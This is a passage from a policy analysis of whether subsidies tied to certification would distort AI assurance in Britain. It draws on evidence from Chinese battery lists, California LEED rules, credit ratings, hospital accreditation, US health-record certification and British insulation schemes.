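The chosen route has a milder version of the same problem, because a professional exam also needs correct answers. The government acknowledges that a regulated profession would be premature, so the consortium is starting with a voluntary code. Before BCS took charge of the consortium, it had also called for assurance professionals to be registered. It may be right, but having taken that position, it is unlikely to conclude that a register is a bad idea.

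Accountants have suggested that some of the necessary standards already exist. Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, a British accountancy body, points out in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that auditors can apply ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work, to AI, though she adds that people disagree about whether it is enough. A general standard can require auditors to be independent and gather sufficient evidence, but it can't specify which test would reveal that a model is deceptive.

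Britain has no results yet, but China and California each tied public money to a standard early in an industry's growth, and economists have measured the results.

### China's list of approved battery makers

China paid generous subsidies for electric cars, and for several years it paid them only if the battery came from an approved maker. The industry ministry first published its list in 2015. CGTN (2019), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the list included 57 makers, all domestic, and set requirements for production capacity, safety and research ability.

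The list kept out some of the world's strongest firms, even though these requirements sound like an ordinary quality standard. LG, the South Korean company, opened a factory in Nanjing in 2015 that could supply more than 100,000 cars. Quartz reports that LG never got on the list, and the factory was sold to the Chinese carmaker Geely in 2017.

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimated the effects of the list from January 2016, when it began to determine which cars got subsidies, to June 2019, when the government dropped it. Battery contracts are secret, so they inferred battery costs from the prices and sales of electric cars in 13 countries. They estimated how much of each price was profit for the carmaker and the battery maker, and used the remainder to calculate the battery's cost. They then simulated the market with and without the list.

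Their results depend mainly on learning by doing, meaning that a firm's costs fall as it gains experience. They found that a battery maker's unit cost fell by 7.5% each time its total past production doubled. A battery that cost $10,000 would cost $9,250 after one doubling and about $8,560 after two. By steering sales to Chinese firms, the list gave them experience that their Japanese and South Korean rivals would otherwise have gained.

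Between 2016 and 2020, Chinese battery makers sold 24% more than they would have without the list, and other makers sold 14% less. The Chinese makers gained $3.17 billion in profit, while Chinese car buyers lost $0.80 billion through higher prices. Chinese carmakers earned less in 2016 and 2017, when some had to switch to more expensive domestic batteries, but more in each of the next three years. Europe, Japan, South Korea and North America together lost $5.88 billion, more than China gained.

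The list worked as industrial policy. The share of electric car models outside China that used Chinese batteries rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11% in 2020, after the list had ended. But the policy might have failed if it had started later. Barwick and colleagues simulated the same policy starting in 2021, when batteries were already much cheaper and foreign makers would have had a longer lead, and found that Chinese makers gained far less and China as a whole lost.

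All these figures depend on the model describing reasonably well how firms set prices. The estimate of learning held up under several assumptions about bargaining between carmakers and battery makers. The simulation of a later start is less reliable because it assumes that the market would have stayed as it was in 2020.

A government might hope to do the same for AI evaluators, who presumably also improve with practice. Britain could, for instance, subsidise only audits by British firms, which would shut out METR and other American evaluators. The early years would then resemble 2016 and 2017, when carmakers had to use worse suppliers, which lowered their profits. Worse AI evaluators could miss faults, and the people harmed by those faults might never benefit from the better evaluators that came later.

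There is also less reason to expect protected evaluators to improve. A carmaker complains if a battery is expensive or loses its charge. A developer that wants a certificate to get the public money may not mind if its evaluator misses problems, so the evaluator could gain years of experience in giving clients what they want.

### Green buildings in California

Californian cities used a gentler method. In the 2000s, some cities began to require that their own new buildings meet a green standard, nearly always LEED, but left private developers free to ignore it. LEED is a rating scheme for environmentally friendly buildings that the US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, started in 1998. Buildings earn points for features that range from cheap ones, such as bicycle racks, to expensive ones, such as cleaning up polluted land. Architects, engineers and other professionals can become accredited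 in LEED by passing an exam.

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, asked whether private developers followed anyway. They compared 26 cities that had adopted such a rule with 180 that had not, between 2001 and 2008. Greener cities are more likely both to adopt the rule and to have green private buildings, so they matched cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Prius hybrids, which they used as a sign of environmental concern. After matching, the two groups were similar in income, education and several other respects.

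In cities with a rule, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED, an increase of about 30%. The number of accredited professionals rose by 9.2 a year more than in similar cities, or 22%, though this result was significant only at the 10% level.

The researchers also looked at neighbouring cities that had not adopted a rule. Private registrations there rose by 12% and accredited professionals by about 10%, compared with cities matched to those neighbours. This helps rule out one alternative explanation, that officials in the cities with a rule were favouring green buildings when they gave out permits. Architects and builders work across city boundaries, so their new skills would spread.

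Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were reluctant to build to LEED until enough professionals understood it, and professionals were reluctant to train until there was work. The city's own buildings provided the first work. In a separate analysis, Simcoe and Toffel estimated that each private LEED registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city, and that more professionals nearby led to more registrations. The deadlock explanation requires both effects.

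The evidence is weaker in the analysis that follows cities over time. Cities with a rule still showed increases, but these were no longer statistically significant, while the increases in neighbouring cities were significant. Before the rules took effect, professionals in the neighbouring cities were already becoming accredited faster than those in similar cities. They may have trained early because they had heard a rule was coming, or those cities may have been different to begin with.

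The study's bigger limit is that it counted buildings registered under the standard and people trained in it, but not energy saved. Some engineering studies find that LEED buildings use less energy than average, but others have questioned whether all of them do. Wide adoption of a standard is not evidence that the standard is good, and the British growth forecast has the same weakness.

Still, California's example is a better fit for AI evaluation than China's. The rule didn't exclude anyone, since any architect could take the exam. It also drew in people with new skills, which is what the British consortium is trying to do. The British equivalent would be for government departments to buy only AI systems that a certified assurance professional had checked. But the cities had a standard ready to use in LEED, which was already becoming the most popular one. Simcoe and Toffel also warn that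 government is an unusually large customer in construction, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

### Paying firms to write standards

A government can also pay for a standard to be written, in the hope that domestic firms will shape the rules of their industry. China does this on a large scale. SESEC's *Translation of the National and Association Standard Subsidies* (2025), from a project funded by the EU and European standards bodies, covers payments in 21 Chinese cities and provinces. A development zone in Shanxi province offers the largest payment, 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) to the lead drafter of an international standard. It offers 1 million yuan for a national standard and 100,000 for a local one.

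Some schemes pay according to a firm's position in the list of drafters. In Yunnan, the lead drafter of a new national standard receives up to 300,000 yuan, the firm named second up to 200,000, and those named third or lower up to 150,000. Many payments depend on a standard being written, whether or not anyone uses it.

This could reward quantity. A firm in Yunnan can get up to 300,000 yuan for writing one broad national standard, but up to 600,000 if it splits the same material into two narrower ones. Some governments have tried to limit this. Sichuan pays a lead drafter up to 300,000 yuan for each national standard but caps what one organisation can get for national and industry standards at 800,000 a year. A firm that has received the maximum for two national standards can therefore get at most 200,000 for a third that year, and nothing for a fourth if the third brings it to the cap.

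Foreign companies disagree about how much harm this has done. *China's Participation in International Standards Setting*, Kamensky's article in the magazine of a group that represents American companies in China, argues that the payments "incentivize quantity over quality" and that the many weak proposals take international committees' time away from good ones. But the article also describes the evidence of Chinese firms flooding committees as anecdotal and not necessarily a trend.

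Carnegie Endowment (2021) looked at comments from American industry on the same question. More than half of the commenters believed that China's political system gives its firms reasons to take part in standard-setting that the market alone would not. The Telecommunications Industry Association, however, thought Chinese misbehaviour was not widespread. The incentive could exist and still have done little damage, since committees can reject bad proposals.

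In 2022 China's own standards agency listed "poor targeting, mediocre performance" among the problems with association standards, which are written by industry groups rather than the state. It encouraged local governments to reward association standards that had achieved remarkable results, according to a translation published by SESEC. The International Trade Administration's *China National Standardization Development* notes that the 2021 national standards plan also called for quality over quantity, but asked for more subsidies as well.

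This evidence doesn't prove that the subsidies caused the poor standards. China only began to allow association standards after reforms that started in 2014, and inexperienced groups might have written weak ones without being paid. A proper test would compare the standards written in provinces before and after they introduced payments, perhaps by counting how many firms adopted each one. Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that the payments gave firms a reason to write too many standards, and that Chinese officials were unhappy with many of the results.

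Paying evaluators to write AI standards would add the risk that they write the standards around tests they already sell. Even an honest evaluator could do this, because it is likely to think its own method is good.

### How a standard gets locked in

Lock-in happens when people keep using a standard after a better one becomes available, because switching would cost too much. It doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

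Suppose a government pays £40,000 to each developer whose model passes tests under method A, which examines how a model answers questions. Evaluators invest in the method. One firm spends £300,000 on software and training, and hires people who know the method well. Developers get used to it, and buyers begin to ask for it in contracts because they recognise the name.

After three years the standard is due for revision. The people who know it best, and whose employers will pay for them to attend meetings, mostly work for firms that sell tests under method A. They fix its obvious flaws, but they have little reason to support a change that would make their employers' £300,000 investment worthless. They may also sincerely believe the method works, since they have spent three years using it.

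Meanwhile, developers have started selling agents that work on their own for days, and the worst faults appear only during long tasks. A new firm invents method B, which tests for these faults. A developer that buys B doesn't get the £40,000, and few want the information enough to pay the whole fee. The new firm therefore stays small, has little evidence that its method works and can't spare anyone for the next committee. People who sell A write the next version of the standard too, and it doesn't cover long tasks.

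Some of this would happen without the subsidy, because evaluators would invest in a popular method anyway. But the subsidy affects a developer's choice between A and B, because B then has to be worth at least £40,000 more to the developer than A, rather than just any amount more.

A standard can become outdated quickly in a young industry. Barwick and colleagues note that one type of lithium battery had 71% of the world market in 2020, while a cheaper type had 6%, which rose to 40% by 2023. A government that had written its subsidy rules around the leading type in 2020 would have been paying firms to avoid the technology that was about to gain market share. Sheehan and colleagues see this as the main danger in China's approach, though they think forcing firms to upgrade might be worth it. ITIF (2021), an American technology policy think tank, gives a similar warning about governments choosing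 which standards are strategic.

Proving lock-in is harder because it requires knowing what people would have used instead. Simcoe and Toffel cannot tell whether the Californian cities locked their markets into LEED or whether everyone was already choosing it, as the most popular scheme, over the main alternative, the federal Energy Star label. They do show that the cities' rules led professionals to invest in LEED-specific skills, which is the first step toward lock-in.

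One way to weaken lock-in is to have a standard expire after two years unless someone outside the evaluation industry argues for renewing it. The government could also reserve committee seats for people who don't sell tests, or spend part of the budget on methods that the standard leaves out, which the British fund might do if it ever opens. Section 112 of the American federal draft goes further and would take away an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete. Ending the subsidy may not be enough, because the advantage it gave can last, as when Chinese battery makers kept gaining market share after the approved list had gone.

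### Letting standards compete

One reply is that the government should accept several standards and let evaluators and developers choose between them. Method B could then qualify for the £40,000 as well. This is close to Connecticut's pilot, which has separate criteria for each evaluator. The objection is that developers would choose whichever standard is easiest to pass.

In Lerner and Tirole's (2006) *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, the owner of a product or idea chooses a certifier. Some certifiers sympathise with the owner, while others care more about the users. The certifier examines the product, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to buy. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users or lets the owner charge more. Owners therefore have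 a reason to accept a tough certifier when users need persuading.

In a made-up example, a developer can afford one assessment. It has a 50% chance of passing a tough standard, and buyers would pay an extra £100,000 for that certificate. It has a 90% chance of passing an easy one, but buyers would pay only £50,000 extra. On average the tough standard is worth £50,000 to the developer and the easy one £45,000, so it chooses the tough one, though a subsidy can change that choice.

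Now the government offers £100,000 for a certificate under either standard. The tough certificate is then worth £200,000, and a 50% chance of passing gives it an expected value of £100,000. The easy one is worth £150,000, and a 90% chance of passing gives it an expected value of £135,000. The developer switches to the easy standard, although buyers still prefer the tough one. A flat subsidy for passing can therefore undermine competition between standards that would work in an ordinary market.

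The government could pay more for the tougher certificate. If it paid £100,000 for the tough one and £50,000 for the easy one, the developer would go back to the tough one, which would be worth £100,000 on average, compared with £90,000 for the easy one. But someone would have to decide which standard was tougher, and the government allowed several standards partly to avoid making that judgement. It might be able to judge roughly by trying out each standard on models with known faults.

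Lerner and Tirole also find that the more attractive a product already is, the friendlier the certifier its owner chooses and the fewer changes the owner has to make. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, offers some evidence for this among bodies that write technical standards. It found that better standards tended to go to bodies that were friendlier to sponsors, and that these bodies demanded fewer concessions.

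This may be harmless for ordinary products, since a good product doesn't need a strict examiner. It is more worrying for AI because customers may already trust the largest developers, which would then have the least need for a tough evaluator. Those developers also tend to build the most capable models, where a missed fault could do the most damage. In Lerner and Tirole's basic model, users judge a product by its value to themselves, so the model largely leaves out harm to people who never bought it.

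A developer that can afford two assessments could try the tough standard first. If it failed, it could still collect £100,000 by passing the easy one, and neither the government nor its customers would know about the failure if the first certifier kept rejections private. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole describe conditions in which sellers do this, starting with a demanding certifier that doesn't disclose rejections and moving to an easier one if it turns them down.

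A government could close this gap by requiring anyone who claims the subsidy to disclose every assessment they have started, including those they failed or abandoned. Buyers could then see which developers got an easy certificate after failing a harder standard. Some developers would respond by never attempting the harder standard, since a failure would become public. To prevent that, the government could delay publication for a few months, giving developers time to fix the fault and retry the same standard.

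## Evaluator quality, and why a certificate that releases money may say less

The critics' second premise is that an evaluator has less reason to be accurate when vendors buy its certificate to obtain public money. The standard definition of accuracy here comes from the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo, who in 1981 defined audit quality as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and also report it. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote the definition and criticise parts of the theory behind it.

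An AI evaluator's quality is the chance that it finds a real fault times the chance that it then reports it, as in the earlier comparison of funding sources. An evaluator that finds 30% of a model's serious faults and reports 90% of those has a quality of 27%. Reporting every fault it finds would raise that only to 30%, but finding twice as many would raise it to 54%. An evaluator that finds 90% and reports 30% of those also has a quality of 27%, but extra staff to look for faults would hardly raise it.

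The definition ignores false alarms, so an evaluator that reported a fault in every product would score 100%. DeAngelo's version also refers to quality as the market perceives it, and buyers can misjudge quality.

### What finding and reporting require

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, which might do such audits themselves.

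At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on what the company tells it. The team can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but not abilities that take skilled effort to draw out or anything the company hides. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and might repeat the company's tests. They can catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, but they examine only a sample and assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

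The third level requires access to all of the company's activities over several years and would expose most concealment. The fourth assumes the company is trying to cheat and uses methods such as checks on the hardware. Neither was feasible when the paper came out in January 2026.

Most of these differences concern the chance of finding a fault, which depends on access, skill and time. Auditors may need the model's internal workings, a version without its safety guardrails (to see the worst it could do if the guardrails failed), incident reports and interviews with staff. Few organisations have experts in AI, computer security and biological weapons, so the paper suggests that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people at specialised nonprofits and government institutes work full-time on evaluating frontier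 AI.

Auditors also need to choose their own methods. If a company picks the tests, the auditor will find only the faults that those tests can reveal. A government that pays only for a fixed list of tests creates the same limit, even if the auditor is honest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the company be able to correct factual errors in a draft report but not shape its conclusions. The auditor should state what it examined, how confident it is and whether the company refused access. The full report should go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, even if the public sees a shorter version.

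The paper very roughly estimates that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. If a government paid the same grant for a certificate at either level, a developer would save at least $400,000 by these estimates if it chose the lower one. Certificates could then become less informative even if auditors hid nothing. The paper favours building audits into public purchasing, but it warns that rules requiring audits could encourage auditors to "churn out" poor ones.

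### When regulation rewards a high rating

The best-developed theory of the second premise concerns credit ratings. A rating agency such as Moody's grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors use the grade as information, but regulators also use it in their rules. Since 1975, for instance, American regulators have let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. A high rating is therefore valuable to a broker even if it gives no new information about the borrower.

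Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, modelled an agency that sells both information and this regulatory advantage. They found that rewarding high ratings always increases the number of highly rated bonds, but can make ratings either more or less informative. If the reward is large enough, the agency does better to stop gathering information and rate generously.

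### An illustration with one evaluator

A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows why the size of the reward matters. One evaluator has 100 clients and captures the full value of its certificates, meaning that it charges whatever each certificate is worth to the client. Four quantities determine whether it should be accurate:

- **I** is what buyers will pay for an accurate certificate, here £20,000.
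- **S** is the public money that a certificate releases.
- **h** is the share of clients that deserve to pass, here 70%.
- **P** is the expected penalty for each wrongful certificate, at first zero.

An accurate evaluator passes 70 clients and earns I + S from each. A lax one passes all 100. Buyers realise that its certificates mean nothing, so each is worth only S, and the evaluator expects to pay P on the 30 that it should have refused. Per client, the accurate evaluator earns h × (I + S) and the lax one earns S − (1 − h) × P. Accuracy pays when the first is larger, which rearranges to:

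S < I × h/(1 − h) + P

With these numbers, the limit is about £46,700. At a grant of £40,000, the accurate evaluator earns £4.2 million and the lax one £4 million. At £60,000, the accurate one earns £5.6 million and the lax one £6 million. A penalty of £30,000 per wrongful certificate would cost the lax evaluator £900,000, which would make accuracy more profitable at that grant and raise the limit to about £76,700.

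| I | h | P | Largest S at which accuracy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 70% | £0 | about £46,700 |
| £20,000 | 70% | £30,000 | about £76,700 |
| £40,000 | 70% | £0 | about £93,300 |
| £5,000 | 70% | £0 | about £11,700 |
| £20,000 | 90% | £0 | £180,000 |
| £20,000 | 50% | £0 | £20,000 |

When 90% of clients deserve to pass, an accurate evaluator turns away few customers and has little to gain from leniency. When only half do, it has much more to gain, so the limit is lowest where bad products are common and buyers most need a good evaluator. In practice the value of I would change as well. If nearly every product were sound, buyers would learn almost nothing from a certificate and would pay little for it, so the £180,000 limit is probably too high.

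Only money that depends on passing counts towards S, so a voucher that pays for any completed audit leaves S at zero. A government contract adds to S the profit the vendor expects from it. If that profit were £2 million, the evaluator would need to expect a penalty of more than £1.95 million per wrongful certificate.

The illustration assumes that buyers quickly notice a lax evaluator. Until they do, the evaluator earns I + S on every certificate, and accuracy is more profitable only if P is greater than I + S. With a £40,000 grant, the penalty would have to be above £60,000. Buyers of AI could take a long time to notice if a fault takes years to cause visible harm, or if nobody can trace the harm to the model.

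A lax evaluator can also save money by skipping the tests. If an honest test costs £5,000 per client and P is zero, the limit falls from £46,700 to £30,000. An evaluator that skips the tests has no faults to conceal because it hasn't looked for any.

When testing is expensive, a reward can also make certificates more informative, as Opp and colleagues say can happen, though their mechanism may be different. Suppose an honest test costs £10,000 and buyers value an accurate certificate at only £5,000. Without public money, nobody would offer honest tests, because 100 tests would cost £1 million and the 70 resulting certificates would bring in £350,000. Now add a £15,000 grant and an expected penalty of £40,000 for each false certificate. Honest testing earns a profit of £400,000, and passing everyone earns £300,000. If the grant is £20,000 instead, honest testing earns £750,000, but passing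 everyone earns £800,000. A slightly larger grant can therefore remove the incentive for honest testing that a modest one created.

### Ratings before and after 1975

In June 1975 the SEC, the American financial regulator, tied brokers' capital requirements to credit ratings. It counted only ratings from officially recognised agencies, of which there were at first three, including Moody's. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, tested whether Moody's ratings became less accurate afterwards. They compared bonds that Moody's had rated by the end of May 1975 with bonds it rated between July 1975 and December 1978, and followed both groups until the end of 1987.

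Among firms with the same rating, those rated after the change were more likely to default. The later published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, reports that firms initially rated Baa, the lowest investment grade, were 19% more likely to later fall to a speculative rating if Moody's had rated them after the change.

New bonds might be riskier than old ones, which have a longer track record. To check for this sort of problem, Behr and colleagues repeated the test with false dates for the rule change and found no similar result. Both groups also went through the 1981–82 recession. S&P, a rival agency, began charging the firms it rated instead of investors in 1974, but Moody's had switched in 1970, so its change doesn't coincide with the new rule.

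The drop in accuracy was larger for small firms, which fits the penalty term in the illustration. An agency's reputation suffers less when a little-known firm fails, so the agency risks less by inflating that firm's rating. But large firms with investment-grade ratings were also more likely to be downgraded later than similar firms rated before the change. Behr and colleagues suggest that Moody's rated these large firms generously because they bring in the most future fees.

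This is good evidence that the 1975 rules made ratings worse, but it can't separate the effect of increasing the reward from the effect of restricting competition. The rules kept new agencies out, and an agency with fewer rivals has less reason to be careful. The reward was also not entirely new, since from 1936 American banks could not invest in bonds listed as speculative in the rating manuals.

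Other studies that Behr and colleagues review help to separate the two. After the SEC recognised the agency DBRS in 2003, its ratings began to affect borrowers' interest rates more, which suggests that ratings do have regulatory value. Egan-Jones, which investors pay, was also recognised, but its ratings did not get worse. This is only one agency, but its record suggests that the reward does less harm when the firm being rated isn't the customer. An AI developer that hires its own auditor is in the same position as the firms that paid Moody's.

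### Accredited hospitals

Accreditation of American hospitals is a closer parallel to certification. To be paid by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must either get accreditation from an approved private body or pass an inspection by a state agency. About 75% choose accreditation and pay for it themselves. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the market.

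Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions. They adjusted for patients' health and for differences between hospitals, since state-inspected hospitals tend to be smaller and more rural.

For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected ones. The difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same, at 2.4%. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), a statistically significant difference. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

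If private accreditors were selling easy passes, accredited hospitals should have done noticeably worse. They did not, which counts against a strong version of the second premise. But hospitals in both groups needed approval to get the same Medicare money, so the study can't show how the money affected approval. It also had no group of unapproved hospitals, so it can't show whether either kind of inspection keeps out bad hospitals. Differences the researchers could not measure, such as how much money a hospital has, might hide the effect of a lenient accreditor.

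The results also suggest that patients learn very little from the certificate, which means that I is small in the illustration. Most of the evaluator's reason to be accurate must then come from penalties and professional pride.

Defenders of accreditation dispute the method. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. The article also cites a count of 170 studies, of which 79% were favourable to accreditation or certification and 2% were negative. That count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Lam and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research looked at hospital procedures that the Joint Commission itself emphasises and inspects. Hospitals that improve on those measures may be aiming at the inspection, as in the first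 premise.

Other research on patients' health is more favorable to accreditation. In the review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, 15 studies found a positive effect on patients' outcomes, five found no effect, and none found overall harm. The studies that found lower death rates came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and some of them compared hospitals that complied well with the standards against hospitals that complied badly. Those comparisons are evidence that the standards measure something useful, but they are weaker evidence about whether accreditors refuse hospitals that fall short.

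Which accreditor a hospital uses seems to make little difference either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV, on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in one, deaths from heart failure. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference. Similar outcomes could mean that both accreditors are strict or that both are lenient.

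The government has its own doubts about accreditors. In June 2026, CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for accreditors, which oversee more than 9,000 health care providers and suppliers. Slater (2026), in *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards*, reports that the agency's concerns included accreditors selling consulting services and giving hospitals advance notice of inspections. Inspectors are less likely to find faults when they give notice, and may be less willing to report them if they also sell consulting.

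The new rules also expand "validation surveys", in which government inspectors check an accreditor's work, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz*. The rules define rates for how far accreditors' results differ from the government's and require some accreditors to publish plans to correct their performance. In the illustration, this raises P. It also gives the government a direct measure of evaluator quality, which death rates can't provide.

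### What the illustration leaves out

In the illustration, the evaluator cares only about money. Many evaluators would refuse to sign a false certificate at any price, and that reluctance works like an extra penalty. If signing one felt as bad as losing £100,000, the limit in the first example would rise from £46,700 to £146,700. But professional norms probably do more to make evaluators report the faults they find than to make them search thoroughly. An auditor who would never hide a fault might still decide that two weeks of testing is enough when the client wants its grant by the end of the month.

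When a strict and a lax evaluator compete and buyers can tell them apart, deserving clients gain an extra £20,000 from the strict one's certificate, so the strict evaluator survives. The 30 undeserving clients go to the lax one and still collect the public money. Competition can therefore preserve good certificates, but it doesn't protect the government's budget unless the government also refuses the lax evaluator's certificates. Behr and colleagues report that research on competition between rating agencies has had mixed results.

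Competition also forces down fees, so an evaluator gains less from each wrongful pass. If it captures only a tenth of a certificate's value, a £30,000 penalty deters it as much as a £300,000 penalty would if it captured the full value. The limit in the first example would then rise to about £346,700. A fairly small penalty could therefore keep evaluators honest in a competitive market, as long as someone enforces it.

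DeAngelo thought that large audit firms would be more honest because an auditor that hides a fault to please one client risks losing its other clients if they find out, and a large firm has more clients to lose. Simunic and Stein object that her argument relies on auditing the same client becoming cheaper over time, which nobody had demonstrated. They also say her link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a fault is vague. A small AI evaluator with excellent engineers could well be better at finding faults than a large accounting firm.

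The penalty term obscures how rarely auditors are penalised for mistakes. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17%. They caution that this rate may not be too low, since auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case. Still, if 30% of wrongful AI certificates were discovered, the regulator acted on 17% of those, and being charged cost an evaluator £500,000, the expected penalty would be only £25,500 per wrongful certificate. The immunity that section 112 of the American federal draft offers to licensed evaluators would also remove most of the risk of lawsuits, leaving loss of the licence as the main threat.

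Finally, the illustration assumes that evaluators earn money only when clients pass. Many charge a fee for the test whatever the result, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says they should. An evaluator that charges £10,000 per test would earn £1 million from 100 clients whether it passed 70 or all of them, so passing the other 30 would bring no immediate reward.

The paper warns that this is not enough, because the client still controls future work and access, as it does in Illinois. A public grant gives the client more reason to use that power. A vendor that knows its product is faulty gets nothing with an honest evaluator and £40,000 with a lax one, so it will take its £10,000 fee to the lax one next year. A flat fee therefore protects accuracy much better when the government, or anyone else with no stake in the grant, chooses the evaluator.

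## Three schemes in which a certificate released public money

If the second premise is right, outside evaluation should be worst where a certificate releases a lot of public money and nobody penalises a wrongful pass. Schemes for American health records, British home insulation and American cloud computing came fairly close to those conditions. In each, public support depended on an outside evaluator's work, and the firm being evaluated chose the evaluator.

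### Electronic health records in America

The HITECH Act of 2009 paid American hospitals and doctors to switch to electronic records. To qualify, they had to use certified software and show "meaningful use" of it, for instance by collecting certain data and adopting secure email. According to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*, 98% of hospitals and 60% of eligible office-based providers took part. The hospitals received $21.8 billion and the office-based providers received $16.2 billion.

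Software vendors got none of this money directly, but their customers needed a certified product to claim it. To get a certificate, a vendor declared that its software met the government's criteria and paid an approved private body to test it.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha measured the effect of the payments by comparing eligible hospitals with hospitals that the act did not cover. The University of Michigan's summary of their study, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), reports that the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. At ineligible hospitals, growth rose from 0.1 points a year to 3.3.

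Annual growth in adoption therefore rose by 11 points with the payments and by 3.2 points without them, so the payments added about 8 points a year. On this estimate, a little over half of the later adoption would not have happened without the payments, a much larger share than for the appliance rebates.

The comparison is imperfect because eligible hospitals were already adopting faster before the act, and that gap might have widened without it. Vendors may also have served eligible hospitals first and made the others wait, which would exaggerate the effect. But the difference is large, which is evidence against critics' claim that hospitals would have bought the systems anyway. Adler-Milstein adds in Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* that the effect was particularly strong at for-profit hospitals. *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of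 electronic health records* reports that adoption rose within a decade from well under a third of hospitals to more than 90%, although small and rural hospitals were slower.

It is less clear that patients benefited. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* reviews earlier research, in which studies of patient satisfaction contradict each other and hospitals that met the "meaningful use" threshold did not spend less per patient or earn higher margins. The evidence that electronic records make care safer is stronger, but most of it compares hospitals that have full systems with hospitals that have little or nothing, so it supports electronic records in general more than the government's particular criteria.

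Those criteria mostly covered processes, such as how many secure messages a hospital sent. Some critics described the result as a "check the box" programme, disconnected from the way doctors and nurses work. It also failed to encourage more advanced uses, such as guiding decisions with patient data. Vendors had to build whatever the criteria listed, which presumably took programmers away from making the software easier to use. It is hard to say how much usability suffered, because once nearly every customer wanted certified software, few uncertified products remained for comparison.

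### Sixteen drug codes

The best-known certification failure involved eClinicalWorks, one of the largest American vendors of health records software. Certification required software to use standardised drug codes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government alleged that the company's programmers typed in the 16 codes required for the test instead of enabling the software to look up any code in a complete database.

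The government also alleged that the software kept an inaccurate log of what users did, sometimes failed to check for dangerous drug interactions, and did not meet the requirement that doctors be able to move their data to a rival's product. As a result, it said, doctors who used the software had claimed public money they were not entitled to. In 2017 the company and some of its staff agreed to pay $155 million to settle these allegations and a claim that the company had paid customers to promote its product. No court found the company liable.

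This is a clear example of engineering for the test, but it is weaker evidence that the money made the certifier dishonest. The government alleged that the company had deceived the certifier, and its announcement does not accuse the certifier. The certifier's problem was finding the fault rather than reporting it. A tester who tried one drug code chosen at random from the full database would probably have exposed the shortcut. The certifier had little reason to try this, since its client wanted to pass and the government had approved the existing test.

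Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the case to light. He sued under a law that lets private individuals bring a claim on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, and he received about $30 million. The settlement required eClinicalWorks to hire an outside organisation to assess its software quality controls for five years and report every six months to both the government and the company.

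At least two other vendors later settled similar allegations, Greenway Health for $57.25 million in 2019 and NextGen Healthcare for $31 million in 2023. In both cases the government alleged that the company had passed by using software prepared specially for the test. Three settlements in a market with hundreds of products do not show that cheating was common. But one of the three firms was among the country's largest vendors, so many doctors may have relied on a certificate that gave them little information.

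### Insulation in British homes

The British case is much worse. The Energy Company Obligation makes larger energy suppliers pay for energy-saving work, mainly in the homes of low-income households, and they recover the cost through customers' bills. Its fourth round, ECO4, began in April 2022, and the smaller Great British Insulation Scheme followed in March 2023. By March 2025 the two had upgraded 304,500 homes at a cost of £4.2 billion. The money comes from a levy rather than taxes, but HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026) confirm that the rules on managing public money apply to levies too.

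The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025) describes how the checks were supposed to work. Of the two required standards, PAS 2030 covered how to install each measure and PAS 2035 covered whether the work suited the house as a whole. UKAS, which also accredits AI certifiers, accredited the eight certifiers that certified the installers. TrustMark, a not-for-profit company with a government licence, registered the firms, kept a record of every job and audited some of them. A "retrofit coordinator" was supposed to oversee each project and act as a check on the installer.

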